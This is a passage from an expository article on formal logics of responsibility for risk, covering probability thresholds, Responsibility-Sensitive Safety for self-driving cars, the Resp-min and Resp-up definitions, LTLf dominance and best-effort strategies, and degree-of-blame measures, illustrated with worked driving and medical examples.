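The same thing could happen with machines. An operator whose vehicles cannot meet a limit would never be responsible for exceeding it, and would have good reason to support a limit that no vehicle could meet. This can be avoided if not operating the vehicle counts as an option. The car in the table can always stop, which brings its risk to 0, so no limit is too strict for it. The adviser has no equivalent option, because leaving the patient untreated is the most dangerous course.

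An agent can also, unexpectedly, be responsible for the risk of each of two harms but not for the risk that both occur. Suppose that driving drunk carries a .05 risk that Alice injures herself and a .05 risk that she injures someone else, and that each risk is .01 if she takes the taxi. At α = .02 she is responsible for each risk. But the probability that both injuries occur if she drives might be only .01, in which case she is not responsible for that combined risk.

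Gladyshev and colleagues prove the general point with an agent that has three options. It can make one harm certain and the other impossible, do the reverse, or give each harm a probability of .5. Suppose that it takes the last option, that the two harms cannot occur together, and that α is 0. The agent is responsible for the risk of each harm, since it could have made either one impossible. It is not responsible for the risk of both, since there was none, or for the risk that one or the other occurs, since that risk was 1 whatever the agent did.

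The inference also fails in the other direction. If rain is certain, and Alice could have made a crash impossible but did not, then at α = 0 she is responsible for the risk of crashing in the rain but not for the risk of rain.

If two groups with no members in common are each responsible, each at its own value of α, the combined group is not responsible at either value, because part of it could have kept the risk down without the rest. Gladyshev and colleagues conclude that one can rarely transfer a verdict from one group, harm or level of risk to another. An investigator therefore has to state all three and check each combination separately.

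### When every option is over the limit

Suppose that a controller has only two options, one with a .03 risk of harm and the other with a .9 risk, and that α is .02. It chooses the second. The risk is far above α, so T1 is satisfied, but T2 is not, because the controller had no option that would have kept the risk at or below .02. The controller is therefore not responsible, and if no other agent could have kept the risk that low, no one is. This is a responsibility gap, a case in which it seems that someone should be responsible for a risk but, under the theory, no one is.

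Such cases are common wherever all the options are dangerous. At α = .02, the medical adviser is not responsible for prescribing A, which has a .55 risk of death, because even the best available treatment has a .10 risk.

A defender of the fixed limit can reply that .02 was too low for a patient who will probably die without treatment. At α = .10 the adviser is responsible for prescribing either A or B, which seems right. But .10 gives the right verdicts because it happens to be the smallest risk available. For a patient whose best treatment had a risk of .15, it would again excuse every choice. If we have to look at the options to choose α, the fixed number serves no purpose, and we might as well ask directly whether the agent passed over a safer option. Two of the definitions in the 2026 paper by Gladyshev and colleagues in effect amount to this test.

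A fixed limit may still be useful where an acceptable option is nearly always available, as in driving, where one can usually slow down. Even there, the definition treats all risks above α alike. If an acceptable option existed, a driver who ran a risk of .021 is responsible in the same sense as one who ran a risk of .9.

### Many small risks

Small risks cause a different problem when they add up. Suppose that a vehicle takes ten steps, each with an independent .02 risk of a collision. No step exceeds the limit of α = .02, so nobody is responsible under this view. But the probability of completing all ten steps without a collision is .98^10, or about .82. The trip therefore carries a collision risk of about .18, roughly nine times the limit.

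One obvious remedy is to apply α to the whole trip, which would allow each step a risk of only about .002. But the trip is not clearly the right unit, since α could equally apply to a year's driving or to everything a company's vehicles do in a day. A limit on probability means little until someone decides what activity or period it covers, and T1 to T3 provide no basis for that decision.

If every state instead recorded the accumulated risk, the vehicle would be responsible for exceeding the limit only when it first did so, even though the trip would keep getting more dangerous. After two steps the total would be about .04. If the vehicle could have stopped after the first step, it would now be responsible, because stopping would have kept the total at .02. It would not be responsible after the third step, because the total was already above the limit before the vehicle chose, and stopping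 could not have lowered it.

### One step back, with perfect information

This odd result arises because T2 looks back only one step. Gladyshev and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, which they accepted to study strategic ability in the simplest setting. It matters whenever someone's mistake was to get into a bad position. Suppose that Alice drives to a party in a remote place, knowing that she will drink and that there are no taxis. When the party ends, every way of getting home is dangerous, so at α = .02 she is not responsible for any of them. She is to blame for choosing to drive there earlier that evening, but T2 does not cover that choice.

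Other theories look further back. Yazdanpanah and colleagues, for instance, ask whether a group could have prevented the outcome at any earlier moment. In the logic of their 2026 paper, Gladyshev and colleagues can look back two steps, or any other fixed number, by repeating the operators for the past and for strategies, but they cannot express that a group could have kept the risk down at some earlier time without specifying how many steps back.

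The 2023 definition also assumes perfect information, meaning that all agents know exactly what situation they are in. Suppose a car can take an icy lane with a .05 risk of a crash or a dry lane with a .01 risk, but its sensors cannot tell them apart. At α = .02, the car is responsible if it happens to take the icy lane, because it could have taken the dry one, but not if it happens to take the dry lane. The model excludes luck in what happens after the choice, but responsibility here still depends on luck in which lane the car chooses. The 2026 paper's version of the threshold definition deals with this by requiring that everyone in the group knew of a way to keep the risk within the limit.

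The 2023 model also does not connect a state's probabilities to the actions that led to it. A modeller could give Alice's safe drive a risk that includes events none of her actions could have brought about. Gladyshev and colleagues propose to fix this by adding an environment player to every model, as they did in Alice's case, and having each state's probability measure cover exactly the results the environment could have produced.

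In 2026 Gladyshev and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about α itself. They wrote that a fixed threshold is of limited use because legal doctrines and endangerment offences do not usually specify a probability that separates responsible from irresponsible behaviour. The law does set numerical limits on things such as speed and blood alcohol, but police can measure those at the roadside, and no instrument can measure a probability of .02.

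### A limit in metres: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars, replaces the limit on probability with a limit on distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

They avoided probabilities for a practical reason. They assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, whose chance of a fatal accident is about one in a million per hour of driving. Demonstrating this on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the testers would have to start again after every change to the software. Even a test without accidents would prove little, because a car that has an accident once in N hours on average has at least a .135 chance of getting through N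 hours without one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are also sceptical about counting near misses instead of accidents. Companies that test self-driving cars often report "disengagements", in which a human safety driver takes over to prevent an accident. Disengagements are more frequent than accidents and so provide more data, but a car that drives only on quiet roads will have few of them. The relation between near misses and accidents also probably does not hold in the rare, difficult situations that matter most.

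RSS aims to ensure that a car never *causes* an accident. It cannot ensure that the car is never in one, because on a busy motorway, with cars on all sides, there may be nothing it can do if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the tort-law principle that people must take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. Reasonable care cannot include preparing for everything that other drivers might do, because then nobody could drive. The rules therefore have to specify what a driver may assume about other drivers.

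For a car that follows another, the safe distance is the gap that is just large enough in the worst case allowed by these assumptions. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the assumptions permit. The rear car takes some time to respond, may even speed up during that time, and then brakes until it stops. The distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B),

or 0 if this comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, u the speed of the front car, and ρ the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a while it is responding and afterwards brakes by at least b, and the front car brakes by at most B.

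Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared respectively. The rear car covers 21 metres while responding and 60.5 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The required distance is sensitive to the assumptions. If the car responds in half a second, about 40 metres is enough. If it has to allow for a front car that stops dead, it needs 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values because they involve a trade-off. A high value of B covers more of what real cars can do, but it makes driving too defensive for traffic to flow normally. RSS therefore still depends on a judgement about acceptable risk. Some cars can brake harder than B, and whoever chooses B is deciding that such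 braking is too rare for other drivers to have to allow for it.

### Dangerous situations without a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when one car follows another at less than the safe distance. The following car must then make a "proper response", which means braking at a rate of at least b from the end of the response time until the gap is safe again. Sideways movement has its own safe distance, and two cars are in danger only when they are too close in both directions. What each car must do depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car has gradually closed in on another from behind, it must brake. If a car moves sideways into the space just in front of another, it must stop moving sideways. The other car must still try to avoid a collision if it can do so without causing a different one.

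Suppose a car in the example above follows 40 metres behind another, and its driver does nothing to increase the distance. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 25 metres, which leaves the rear car 65 metres in which to stop. The rear car responds after 1 second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 70 metres and crashes. If the front car never brakes, there is no crash and nobody notices anything. The situation was equally dangerous in both cases, and the rear car failed to make the proper response in both.

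But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the word "responsible" only where there has been a crash. In their definition, a car that fails to respond properly "is responsible for the accident". If there is no accident, the car is still at fault under the rules, but it is not responsible for anything. RSS therefore suits those who want to keep R1, because it gives them a standard for identifying faults in driving. Someone who prefers Gladyshev and colleagues' approach could use the same rules and hold the car responsible for failing to respond properly.

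Being in a dangerous situation is not a fault, since another driver may have created it. A car is at fault only for what it does from the moment the situation becomes dangerous. The 2017 paper usually calls this moment the "Danger Threshold time", but in some places it uses the slightly confusing term "blame time".

RSS also handles the two cases that caused trouble for α better than T1 to T3 do. A car that is already too close and cannot restore the safe distance at once must still brake, so it can be criticized for not braking even if every option was over the limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove by induction that there will be no collisions if all cars respond properly, so safe moments do not add up to a dangerous trip. Two cars cannot collide without first being in a dangerous situation, and a proper response always gets them out of it before they collide, so each safe moment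 leads to another. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this for cars travelling one behind another, using a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

However, the guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If one front car in a thousand brakes harder than B, the risk of meeting one accumulates over trips, as it did over the vehicle's ten steps.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In this version, drivers must avoid aggressive driving but may drive assertively. Such a permission is an important part of any fixed limit. A driver who keeps just over the safe distance has done enough, even if a larger gap would have been safer. Likewise, at α = .02, Alice has done enough if she takes any way home with a risk of .02 or less.

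### Current standing in standards

IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE first published in 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about the foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers have to consider when they build safety models for automated driving. It does not standardise the RSS formula.

According to IEEE (2026), an amendment published in May 2026 extends the standard to more scenarios and kinds of road user. The group now has eight voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, but not Intel or Mobileye. In April 2025 it also published IEEE 3321, a guide to applying the assumptions. The guide covers how to find suitable values for them, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to do. IEEE points out that following the guide does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

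## The view that blame is for passing over a safer option

Endangerment law seldom specifies how probable a harm must be before the risk becomes criminal. The New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the second degree* (2014) is typical in making it an offence to recklessly create "a substantial risk of serious physical injury to another person", which leaves courts to decide what "substantial" means. In Colorado, prosecutors charged a skier named Hall with reckless manslaughter, but a lower court found no probable cause, reasoning that skiing too fast for the conditions is not "likely" to kill anyone. The state's supreme court disagreed and held that a risk can be substantial even if the harm is less likely than not (vLex, *People v. Hall*). According to the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024), courts must consider both how likely the result is and how much harm it would do.

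No single α could implement this test, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing someone may be substantial when the same chance of bruising someone is not. The risk must also be unjustifiable, which depends partly on what else the person could have done. Gladyshev and colleagues (2026) therefore compare the risk an agent ran with other risks in the same situation. They want to blame agents who create a substantial risk "while they had more prudent options", and they offer two definitions. One compares the agent's risk with that of the safest option, and the other compares it with the baseline risk.

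### The two definitions

Both definitions use a new logic that, unlike the 2023 model, ties a situation's probabilities to the actions that led to it. All the situations that can result from the same combination of actions share one probability measure, under which their probabilities add up to 1.

The definitions rely on four operators:

- **Pr(φ) ≥ r** means that the probability of φ is at least r, and similarly for <, ≤, > and =;
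- **[d]φ** means that φ is certain to hold after a group takes the actions d, whatever anyone else does;
- **E(G)φ** means that every member of group G knows that φ;
- **Yφ** means that φ was true one step earlier (Y stands for "yesterday").

The 2023 logic can express that a group had some way of enforcing φ, but not which actions would do it. With [d], formulas can name the actions and therefore also state who knew they would work. For example, if a patient survives treatment A, the logic can express that the patient is alive, that the probability of death was .55, and that one step earlier the adviser knew treatment C would make that probability .10.

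Let F be the set of values that probabilities can take in the model. A group G is responsible for not keeping the risk of φ as low as possible if:

Resp-min(G, φ) = ∃r ∈ F [ Pr(φ) ≥ r ∧ Y( ∃d E(G)[d](Pr(φ) < r) ∧ ¬∃e E(H)[e](Pr(φ) < r) for every H ⊂ G ) ]

Under this definition, a group G is responsible if there is some value r such that the risk is now at least r, one step earlier everyone in G knew of the same actions by G that would have brought it below r, and no smaller group within G was in that position. Nobody sets r in advance, whereas a regulator would have to set α. An agent acting alone is responsible if it knew of a less risky option than the one it chose.

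The definition of responsibility for raising the risk is:

Resp-up(G, φ) = ∃r ∈ F [ Pr(φ) > r ∧ Y( Pr(φ) = r ∧ ∃d E(G)[d](Pr(φ) ≤ r) ∧ ¬∃e E(H)[e](Pr(φ) ≤ r) for every H ⊂ G ) ]

Here r has to be the baseline, because the formula requires the risk to have been exactly r one step earlier. The group is responsible if the risk is now higher than r and its members knew how to prevent the rise.

The table applies both definitions to the running examples, assuming the agents know the probabilities. As with the threshold, the verdicts are the same whether or not anyone comes to harm.

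| Choice | Baseline | Risk chosen | Safest option | Responsible for not minimising? | Responsible for raising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser prescribes A | .60 | .55 | .10 | yes | no |
| Adviser prescribes B | .60 | .30 | .10 | yes | no |
| Adviser prescribes C | .60 | .10 | .10 | no | no |
| Car keeps its speed | .001 | .001 | 0 | yes | no |
| Car speeds up | .001 | .005 | 0 | yes | yes |
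| Car stops | .001 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Alice takes the taxi | not specified | .01 | .01 | no | depends on the baseline |
| Alice drives drunk | not specified | .05 | .01 | yes | depends on the baseline |

Resp-min also removes the responsibility gap that a fixed limit left. Under Resp-min, the controller that chose a .9 risk over a .03 risk is responsible simply because .03 is less than .9.

Since r can vary, Resp-min can apply both to a group and to part of that group. Suppose the risk is .50, and agent *a* could have reduced it to .30 alone or to .10 with agent *b*'s help. With r = .50, *a* is responsible alone. With r = .30, *a* and *b* are responsible together, since neither could have brought the risk below .30 without the other. Under the threshold definition, no single α can make both a group and part of that group responsible.

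### Safest option or baseline?

Each definition gives the wrong answer in one of the two examples that Gladyshev and colleagues designed. Under Resp-min, a car is responsible for driving along a highway at a steady speed. Under Resp-up, an adviser is not responsible for giving a patient a treatment with a .55 chance of death when one with a .10 chance was available, because the chance would have been .60 without treatment.

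Gladyshev and colleagues think that different settings need different definitions, so they don't choose between the two. They regard the logic, which can express both, as their main contribution. That is reasonable for logicians, but anyone who applies the logic still has to choose, and for treatment A the choice determines the verdict. The choice could depend on what the agent has undertaken to do. A patient consults a health adviser to reduce a risk, so an adviser that leaves most of that risk in place has failed at its task. Other road users mainly need a car not to add to the danger they already face. This would explain why each definition suits one example, though the logic doesn't represent this difference in duties.

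The baseline also needs a clearer meaning than the examples give it, because Alice's responsibility under Resp-up depends on its value. If the baseline is .01, she is responsible for driving drunk but not for taking the taxi. If it is 0, because she can't crash while sitting in the bar, both ways home raise the risk. She is then responsible for either one if she could have stayed at the bar. If she had to leave, she is responsible for neither, even if she drove drunk, because she could not have kept the risk at 0.

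A second difficulty is that the baseline changes over time. A car that speeds up is responsible at that step, but one step later its baseline is .005, so continuing at the same speed does not raise the risk. A car that has always driven dangerously therefore never becomes responsible for continuing. Conversely, suppose that treatment C has lowered a patient's risk to .10 and the adviser then switches to B, raising it to .30. The adviser is responsible for raising the risk, although the patient is better off than with no treatment.

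The medical story also doesn't match its model. In the story, .60 is the probability that the patient will die if nobody does anything. But probabilities in this model are backward-looking, so the .60 attached to the initial situation is formally the probability that the patient would have died already. The two probabilities are equal if the danger stays the same from one step to the next, which may be roughly true of a car on a highway but often isn't true of an illness.

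Resp-min avoids all these questions because it does not use the baseline, but it is too strict. A car that must always take the safest option would have to stop at every parking lot, and probably should not set out at all, since parking is safer than driving. Resp-min can also be impossible to satisfy when there are two harms. Suppose braking hard lowers the risk of hitting a pedestrian from .02 to .01 but raises the risk of a rear-end collision from .01 to .02. Whatever the car does, it is responsible for not minimising one of the two risks. An investigator could combine the two harms into the single harm "somebody is hurt", but would then have to treat every injury as equally bad.

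### Knowing which option is safer

In both formulas, "there are actions d" comes before "everyone in G knows". The order matters for the same reason as in the locked safe example. Suppose an adviser has two drugs for a patient who may have an allergy. One drug would reduce the risk of death to .10 and the other to .55, but which is which depends on the allergy, and the adviser has no way to find out whether the patient has it. The adviser knows that one drug is better but not which one, so it is not responsible if it picks the worse one.

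Gladyshev and colleagues hold a group responsible only if every member knows which actions are safer. They think *distributed knowledge*, which is what the members could work out by pooling their information, is too little for blame. They consider *common knowledge*, which means that everybody knows, everybody knows that everybody knows, and so on without end, too much to require. Their choice is lenient towards teams that communicate badly. If one doctor knows about the allergy and another knows which drug suits allergic patients, neither knows what to prescribe, so the pair is not responsible even if they could have found out with a phone call.

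The law is less lenient than the formulas, which don't account for what an agent should have known. Under the Colorado test, a court may infer that a defendant consciously disregarded a risk from what a reasonable person with the same background would have understood, as well as from what the defendant knew.

The knowledge requirement does not remove all luck. The car in the earlier example cannot tell an icy lane, with a .05 risk of a crash, from a dry one with a .01 risk. It is no longer responsible for taking the icy lane, because it knew of no option with a risk below .05. But this changes if the car can also stop on the shoulder, at a known risk of .02. If it drives on and happens to take the icy lane, it is responsible under Resp-min, because it knew that stopping carried less than a .05 risk. If it happens to take the dry lane, it is not responsible, because its actual risk of .01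 was lower than the risk of stopping. The car took the same gamble both times, but the verdicts differ because the formulas use the agent's knowledge to decide which alternatives count and measure its choice by the true risk.

### Why there are only finitely many probabilities

F, the set of allowed probabilities, is finite and contains at least 0 and 1, whereas probability logics normally allow any number between 0 and 1. The restriction arises because both definitions establish that an agent passed over a safer option by comparing the probability of a harm in the actual situation with its probability in a situation that another choice would have produced. Most probability logics cannot make this comparison, since they can compare the probabilities of different events only within one situation.

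Gladyshev and colleagues name one exception, a logic by Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella that allows statements of the form "there is a real number x such that ...". It could express Resp-min directly, but an axiom system for such a logic would have to include every valid formula about real closed fields, the algebraic structures that behave like the real numbers. If F is finite, "there is an r in F" abbreviates an "or" with one clause for each value, so the logic can stay propositional.

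They argue that this loses little, because people often grade risks in categories anyway. Medicine leaflets, for example, list side effects that occur in "fewer than 1 in 1000" or "fewer than 1 in 10000" patients. However, fewer choices can be criticised when the categories are coarser. If a hospital grades both a .30 and a .55 risk of death as "high", an adviser that can offer only A or B is not responsible for choosing A.

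Like the earlier logic, this one is complete and decidable, and a program can check a formula in a given model in time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. But the formulas can be very long, because "there are actions d" also abbreviates an "or" with one clause for every combination of actions. Ten agents with three actions each require 59,049 clauses.

### Allowing a margin

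Both definitions have zero tolerance, so a car is responsible for not minimising a risk even if it could have lowered that risk by only one in a billion. Gladyshev and colleagues suggest a variant of Resp-min with a tolerance ε, in which the condition Pr(φ) ≥ r becomes Pr(φ) ≥ r + ε. The variant is meant to hold an agent responsible only if its risk exceeded the lowest available risk by more than ε.

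On that reading, a single margin, ε = .002, gives plausible verdicts for every choice in the table. Keeping the car's speed carries .001 more risk than necessary, which is within the margin. The excess risk is .005 for speeding up, .04 for Alice's drunk drive, .20 for treatment B and .45 for treatment A, all above the margin.

The formula doesn't quite express this idea, because r still has to be a value in F. For the adviser to be responsible for prescribing B, F must contain an r that is greater than .10 and no greater than .30 − .002 = .298. If F contains only the probabilities in the medical example, it has no such value, and the adviser is not responsible even though B is three times as dangerous as C. A modeller can fix this by adding values to F. It would be neater to move the strict inequality, so that the agent's risk must be greater than r + ε and the available risk at most r. Then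 r can be the lowest available risk itself, and the agent meets the condition when their risk exceeds it by more than ε.

A larger problem is that ε is a fixed number, and the reason for comparing options was that the law doesn't set one. ε is better than α in one respect. It limits only the risk that the agent could have avoided, so for a single agent a stricter ε can only make more choices blameworthy, and can't excuse drunk drivers by ruling out taxis. But as with α, small risks can add up over repeated choices. If a vehicle could have avoided all risk but takes a risk of .002 at each of ten steps, it stays within the margin every time and still ends up with an avoidable risk of about .02. A fixed margin also doesn't reflect how much the agent would have had to give up to take the safer option. A margin of .002 may be unreasonably strict for a car in heavy traffic and far too lax for one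 that could remove the risk by switching on its lights.

### Comparing options without numbers

The accounts so far assume that someone can assign a probability to each option. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (2025), the published version of the 2024 preprint by De Giacomo and colleagues, does not require probabilities. LTLf (linear temporal logic on finite traces) is a language for describing finite sequences of events with words such as "next", "until" and "eventually".

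The theory covers a single agent. Everything else, including the weather and any other agents, is part of the environment, which has its own strategies. One strategy for the agent and one for the environment together determine exactly what happens, so the model contains no chance. The agent is uncertain only about which strategy the environment will follow. A formula called the environment specification defines what the environment can do.

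The theory compares the agent's strategies by *dominance*. A strategy dominates another with respect to avoiding a harm if it avoids the harm in every environment where the other does. It *strictly* dominates the other if it also avoids the harm in at least one environment where the other fails. A *dominant* strategy dominates every alternative, and a *best-effort* strategy is one that no alternative strictly dominates.

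The robot that looks after a plant illustrates the difference. Suppose that the plant needs water exactly once a day, and rain counts.

| Robot's plan | No rain | One shower | Two showers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never water | too dry | right | too wet |
| Water once | right | too wet | too wet |
| Water twice | too wet | too wet | too wet |

Never watering strictly dominates watering twice, because never watering works if there is one shower, while watering twice never works. Each of the first two plans succeeds in some weather where the other fails, so neither dominates the other. Both are best-effort, but neither is dominant.

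A robot might leave a plant alone in the morning and water it in the afternoon only if it has not rained. This plan does not dominate watering every morning regardless, although it looks better, because the model allows for environments where it rains twice if the robot skips the morning watering and stays dry if the robot waters. Real weather does not depend on what the robot does, but such environments count as possible unless a designer excludes them, and they make dominance hard to achieve.

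Researchers originally studied best-effort strategies as a way to construct controllers automatically. The usual aim is a strategy that guarantees a goal in every possible environment. If none exists, the agent "just gives up", as *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) puts it. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes earlier work by Marco Faella on how a controller should act when it can no longer guarantee success. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes what a best-effort strategy does from any point onwards. If the agent can guarantee the goal, the strategy guarantees it. If the goal is possible only with the environment's cooperation, the strategy achieves it in at least some environments that cooperate. If the goal has become impossible, the agent may take any permitted action.

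De Giacomo and colleagues use these ideas to distinguish two kinds of passive responsibility. An agent anticipates *weak* passive responsibility for a harm if, in some possible environment, its strategy leads to the harm and another strategy would have avoided it. It anticipates *strong* passive responsibility if the other strategy also dominates the one it chose. They prove that an agent anticipates weak responsibility exactly when its strategy is not dominant, and strong responsibility exactly when its strategy is not best-effort.

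Dominant strategies rarely exist, so an agent often can't avoid weak responsibility. In the table, watering once can go wrong if it rains, and never watering can go wrong if it doesn't. Best-effort strategies always exist, so an agent can always avoid strong responsibility, which the preprint calls "inexcusable". A robot that chose either plan and was unlucky can plead that it did not know whether it would rain. A robot that watered twice does not have this excuse, because never watering would have been at least as good in any weather.

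### Does the harm have to occur?

Gladyshev and colleagues (2026) cite De Giacomo and colleagues' theory as another that does not require the harm to occur. They write that its notions assess whether the agent did its best but "do not take into account whether the outcome is actually realized". This is true of only half the theory, because De Giacomo and colleagues define both kinds of passive responsibility twice, once for anticipation and once for attribution.

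| Notion | Time of judgement | Must the harm occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or strong passive responsibility, anticipated | before the result | no, it only has to be possible |
| Weak or strong passive responsibility, attributed | after the result | yes |
| Active responsibility | either | the agent's strategy makes it certain |

The theory attributes passive responsibility to an agent only if the harm happened and another strategy would have avoided it in some environment consistent with the history. For the strong kind, this other strategy must also dominate the agent's own. If the self-driving car keeps its speed and has no accident, it anticipated strong passive responsibility when it made its choice, because stopping would have ruled out an accident in every environment. Afterwards, however, there is nothing to attribute to it. So the theory as a whole keeps R1, and anyone who wants to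 use it for near misses has to apply the test for anticipation after the episode is over. The mathematics allows this, since the test refers only to the strategy and the possible environments. But De Giacomo and colleagues describe anticipated responsibility as responsibility that the agent *could* incur, and a car that got through safely did not incur it.

The idea of anticipation comes from Parker and colleagues. In their main example, a self-driving car approaches a junction and knows that another car is nearby but not whether it has already crossed. Each car can move or wait in each of two steps, and they collide if both try to cross in the same step. A car that moves in the first step anticipates passive responsibility for a collision, even if the other car turns out to have crossed already. A car that waits in both steps cannot collide, so it anticipates none. But it becomes actively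 responsible for not getting across, the same difficulty as with the car that must always stop.

Parker and colleagues also show that this kind of reasoning can help agents who share a goal. If each agent picks a plan under which it does not anticipate passive responsibility for failure, they will achieve the goal whenever it is achievable, even if they cannot communicate and none of them could guarantee success alone. The result requires every agent to have such a plan, and often one of them does not.

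### What checking costs

*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* analyzes how hard it is for a program to check each kind of responsibility. The difficulty depends on which part of the input grows.

| Kind of responsibility | Formula for the harm | Environment specification | Strategy | History (attribution only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial | does not apply |
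| Weak passive | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| Strong passive | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial | polynomial |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows how to solve them in polynomial time. 2EXPTIME allows much longer running times, which can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. That is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. These are worst cases, and the formulas for a harm and an environment may be short. The strategy and the history could be very long in a working system, but they add comparatively little to the computation.

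Strong responsibility is harder to check than weak responsibility. To show weak responsibility, a program needs to find only one pair of histories, one in which the agent's strategy leads to the harm and one in which a different strategy avoids it in the same environment. For strong responsibility, the program has to work out what the agent could have achieved from every point that its strategy might reach. It gives each point a value of +1 if the agent can guarantee avoiding the harm from there, 0 if the agent can avoid it only with luck, and −1 if the harm is inevitable. It then checks whether the strategy achieves the best available value at every point, as a best-effort strategy must.

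### Remote dangers and likely ones

The main objection to dominance is that it treats a remote danger like a likely one. Taking a taxi does not dominate driving drunk, because Alice's taxi might crash on a night when her own car would have got her home. Driving drunk is therefore a best-effort strategy for avoiding a crash, and if she crashes, she has only weak responsibility, as she would if the taxi had crashed. Similarly, the adviser that prescribes A avoids strong responsibility if some patient might survive on A and die on C, even if A kills nine patients in ten and C kills one in a million.

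Dominance can also be too strict a test for blame. Stopping the car removes all risk of an accident, so it strictly dominates keeping the same speed, even if the risk of driving on is one in a billion. Parker and colleagues noticed the underlying problem in their earlier model, where an agent is passively responsible for a harm that it merely considered possible. They wrote that it would be more intuitive to require the harm to be "reasonably likely" from the agent's point of view, but the model had no probabilities, so it could not express this.

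De Giacomo and colleagues can reply that they assume an agent with no information about which environments are more likely, and such an agent has to treat remote and likely dangers alike. They can add that a verdict based on dominance does not depend on probability estimates. If one strategy avoids a harm in every environment in which another does, it is at least as likely to avoid the harm, whatever probabilities one assigns to the environments. If the dominance is strict, it is more likely to avoid the harm under any assignment that gives some probability to the environments where only it succeeds. An agent that chose the worse strategy therefore can't defend itself by disputing the probabilities.

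The reply works well for blaming an agent who makes a dominated choice, but it gives no reason to excuse a choice just because it is not dominated. Almost nobody thinks that the possibility of a taxi crash excuses drunk driving, and almost everybody knows that drunk driving is more dangerous, even if they would dispute the figures of .01 and .05. A better model can sometimes supply the missing dominance relation. If a patient's illness has a fixed severity, and everyone who would survive on A would also survive on C, then always prescribing C dominates always prescribing A. If some patients can survive only on A, then A is strictly better for those patients alone, and C no longer dominates. Alice's two journeys have no such structure, because whether one would end in a crash tells us little about the other. Blaming her for driving therefore requires at least a rough judgement that driving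 was more likely to end in a crash.

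## The view that blame comes in degrees, set by avoidable risk and cost

Under both Resp-min and a fixed limit of α = .10, the medical adviser is responsible for prescribing either treatment A or treatment B. Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, describe most analysis of responsibility among several agents as "typically binary" in this way. But A leaves a .55 risk of death and B only .30, so prescribing A seems much more blameworthy. Two measures can express this difference because they treat blame as a number from 0 to 1. Joseph Halpern developed the first with Hana Chockler and the second with Max Kleiman-Weiner.

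### Expected responsibility

An action's degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), assumes that all the facts are known. Someone about to act rarely knows them all, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*. Before acting, the agent considers various situations possible and gives each a probability. A situation consists of a causal model and a context, so the agent can be unsure both about the facts (does the patient have high blood pressure?) and about how the world works (does the drug have side effects?). The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over these situations:

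degree of blame = sum over all situations of Pr(situation) × (degree of responsibility of the action in that situation)

In their example, Suzy is about to throw her rock at the bottle and thinks that four situations are equally likely.

| Situation | Degree of responsibility of Suzy's throw |
|---|---|
| Billy has already shattered the bottle | 0 |
| Billy throws extra hard, and both rocks hit at the same instant | 1/2 |
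| Billy throws, but Suzy's rock hits first | 1 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 |

Her degree of blame is ¼ × 0 + ¼ × ½ + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 = 5/8. If the model excludes unreasonable contingencies, the third entry falls from 1 to ½, and the total falls from 5/8 to ½.

An agent can be to blame for a harm without being responsible for it. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and kill him, knowing that one rifle holds live bullets and the others blanks, but not which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but all ten have the same degree of blame, 1/10.

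The measure gives Alice some blame even for taking the taxi, the safest way home. Suppose the model's only variables are her choice and whether she crashes, and that whether the taxi would crash on a given night is independent of whether her own car would. Driving drunk has a degree of responsibility of 1 on nights when her car would crash and the taxi would not, so its degree of blame is .05 × .99 = .0495. By the same reasoning, taking the taxi has a degree of blame of .01 × .95 = .0095. That is much lower, but it is hard to see why she should get any blame for it. The measure counts the nights when the taxi would have been the worse choice without weighing them against the nights when it would have been the better one.

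### The difference an alternative would have made

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, make that comparison. For a harm φ, an action *a* and an alternative *a′*, they define

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if *a*) − Pr(φ if *a′*)).

This is how much the alternative would have lowered the probability of the harm, or 0 if it would not have lowered it. For Alice's drunk drive it is .04, which is also the difference between the two degrees of blame just calculated. For the taxi it is 0. Beckers's formula starts with the same kind of subtraction, but he counts the result only if the harm happens.

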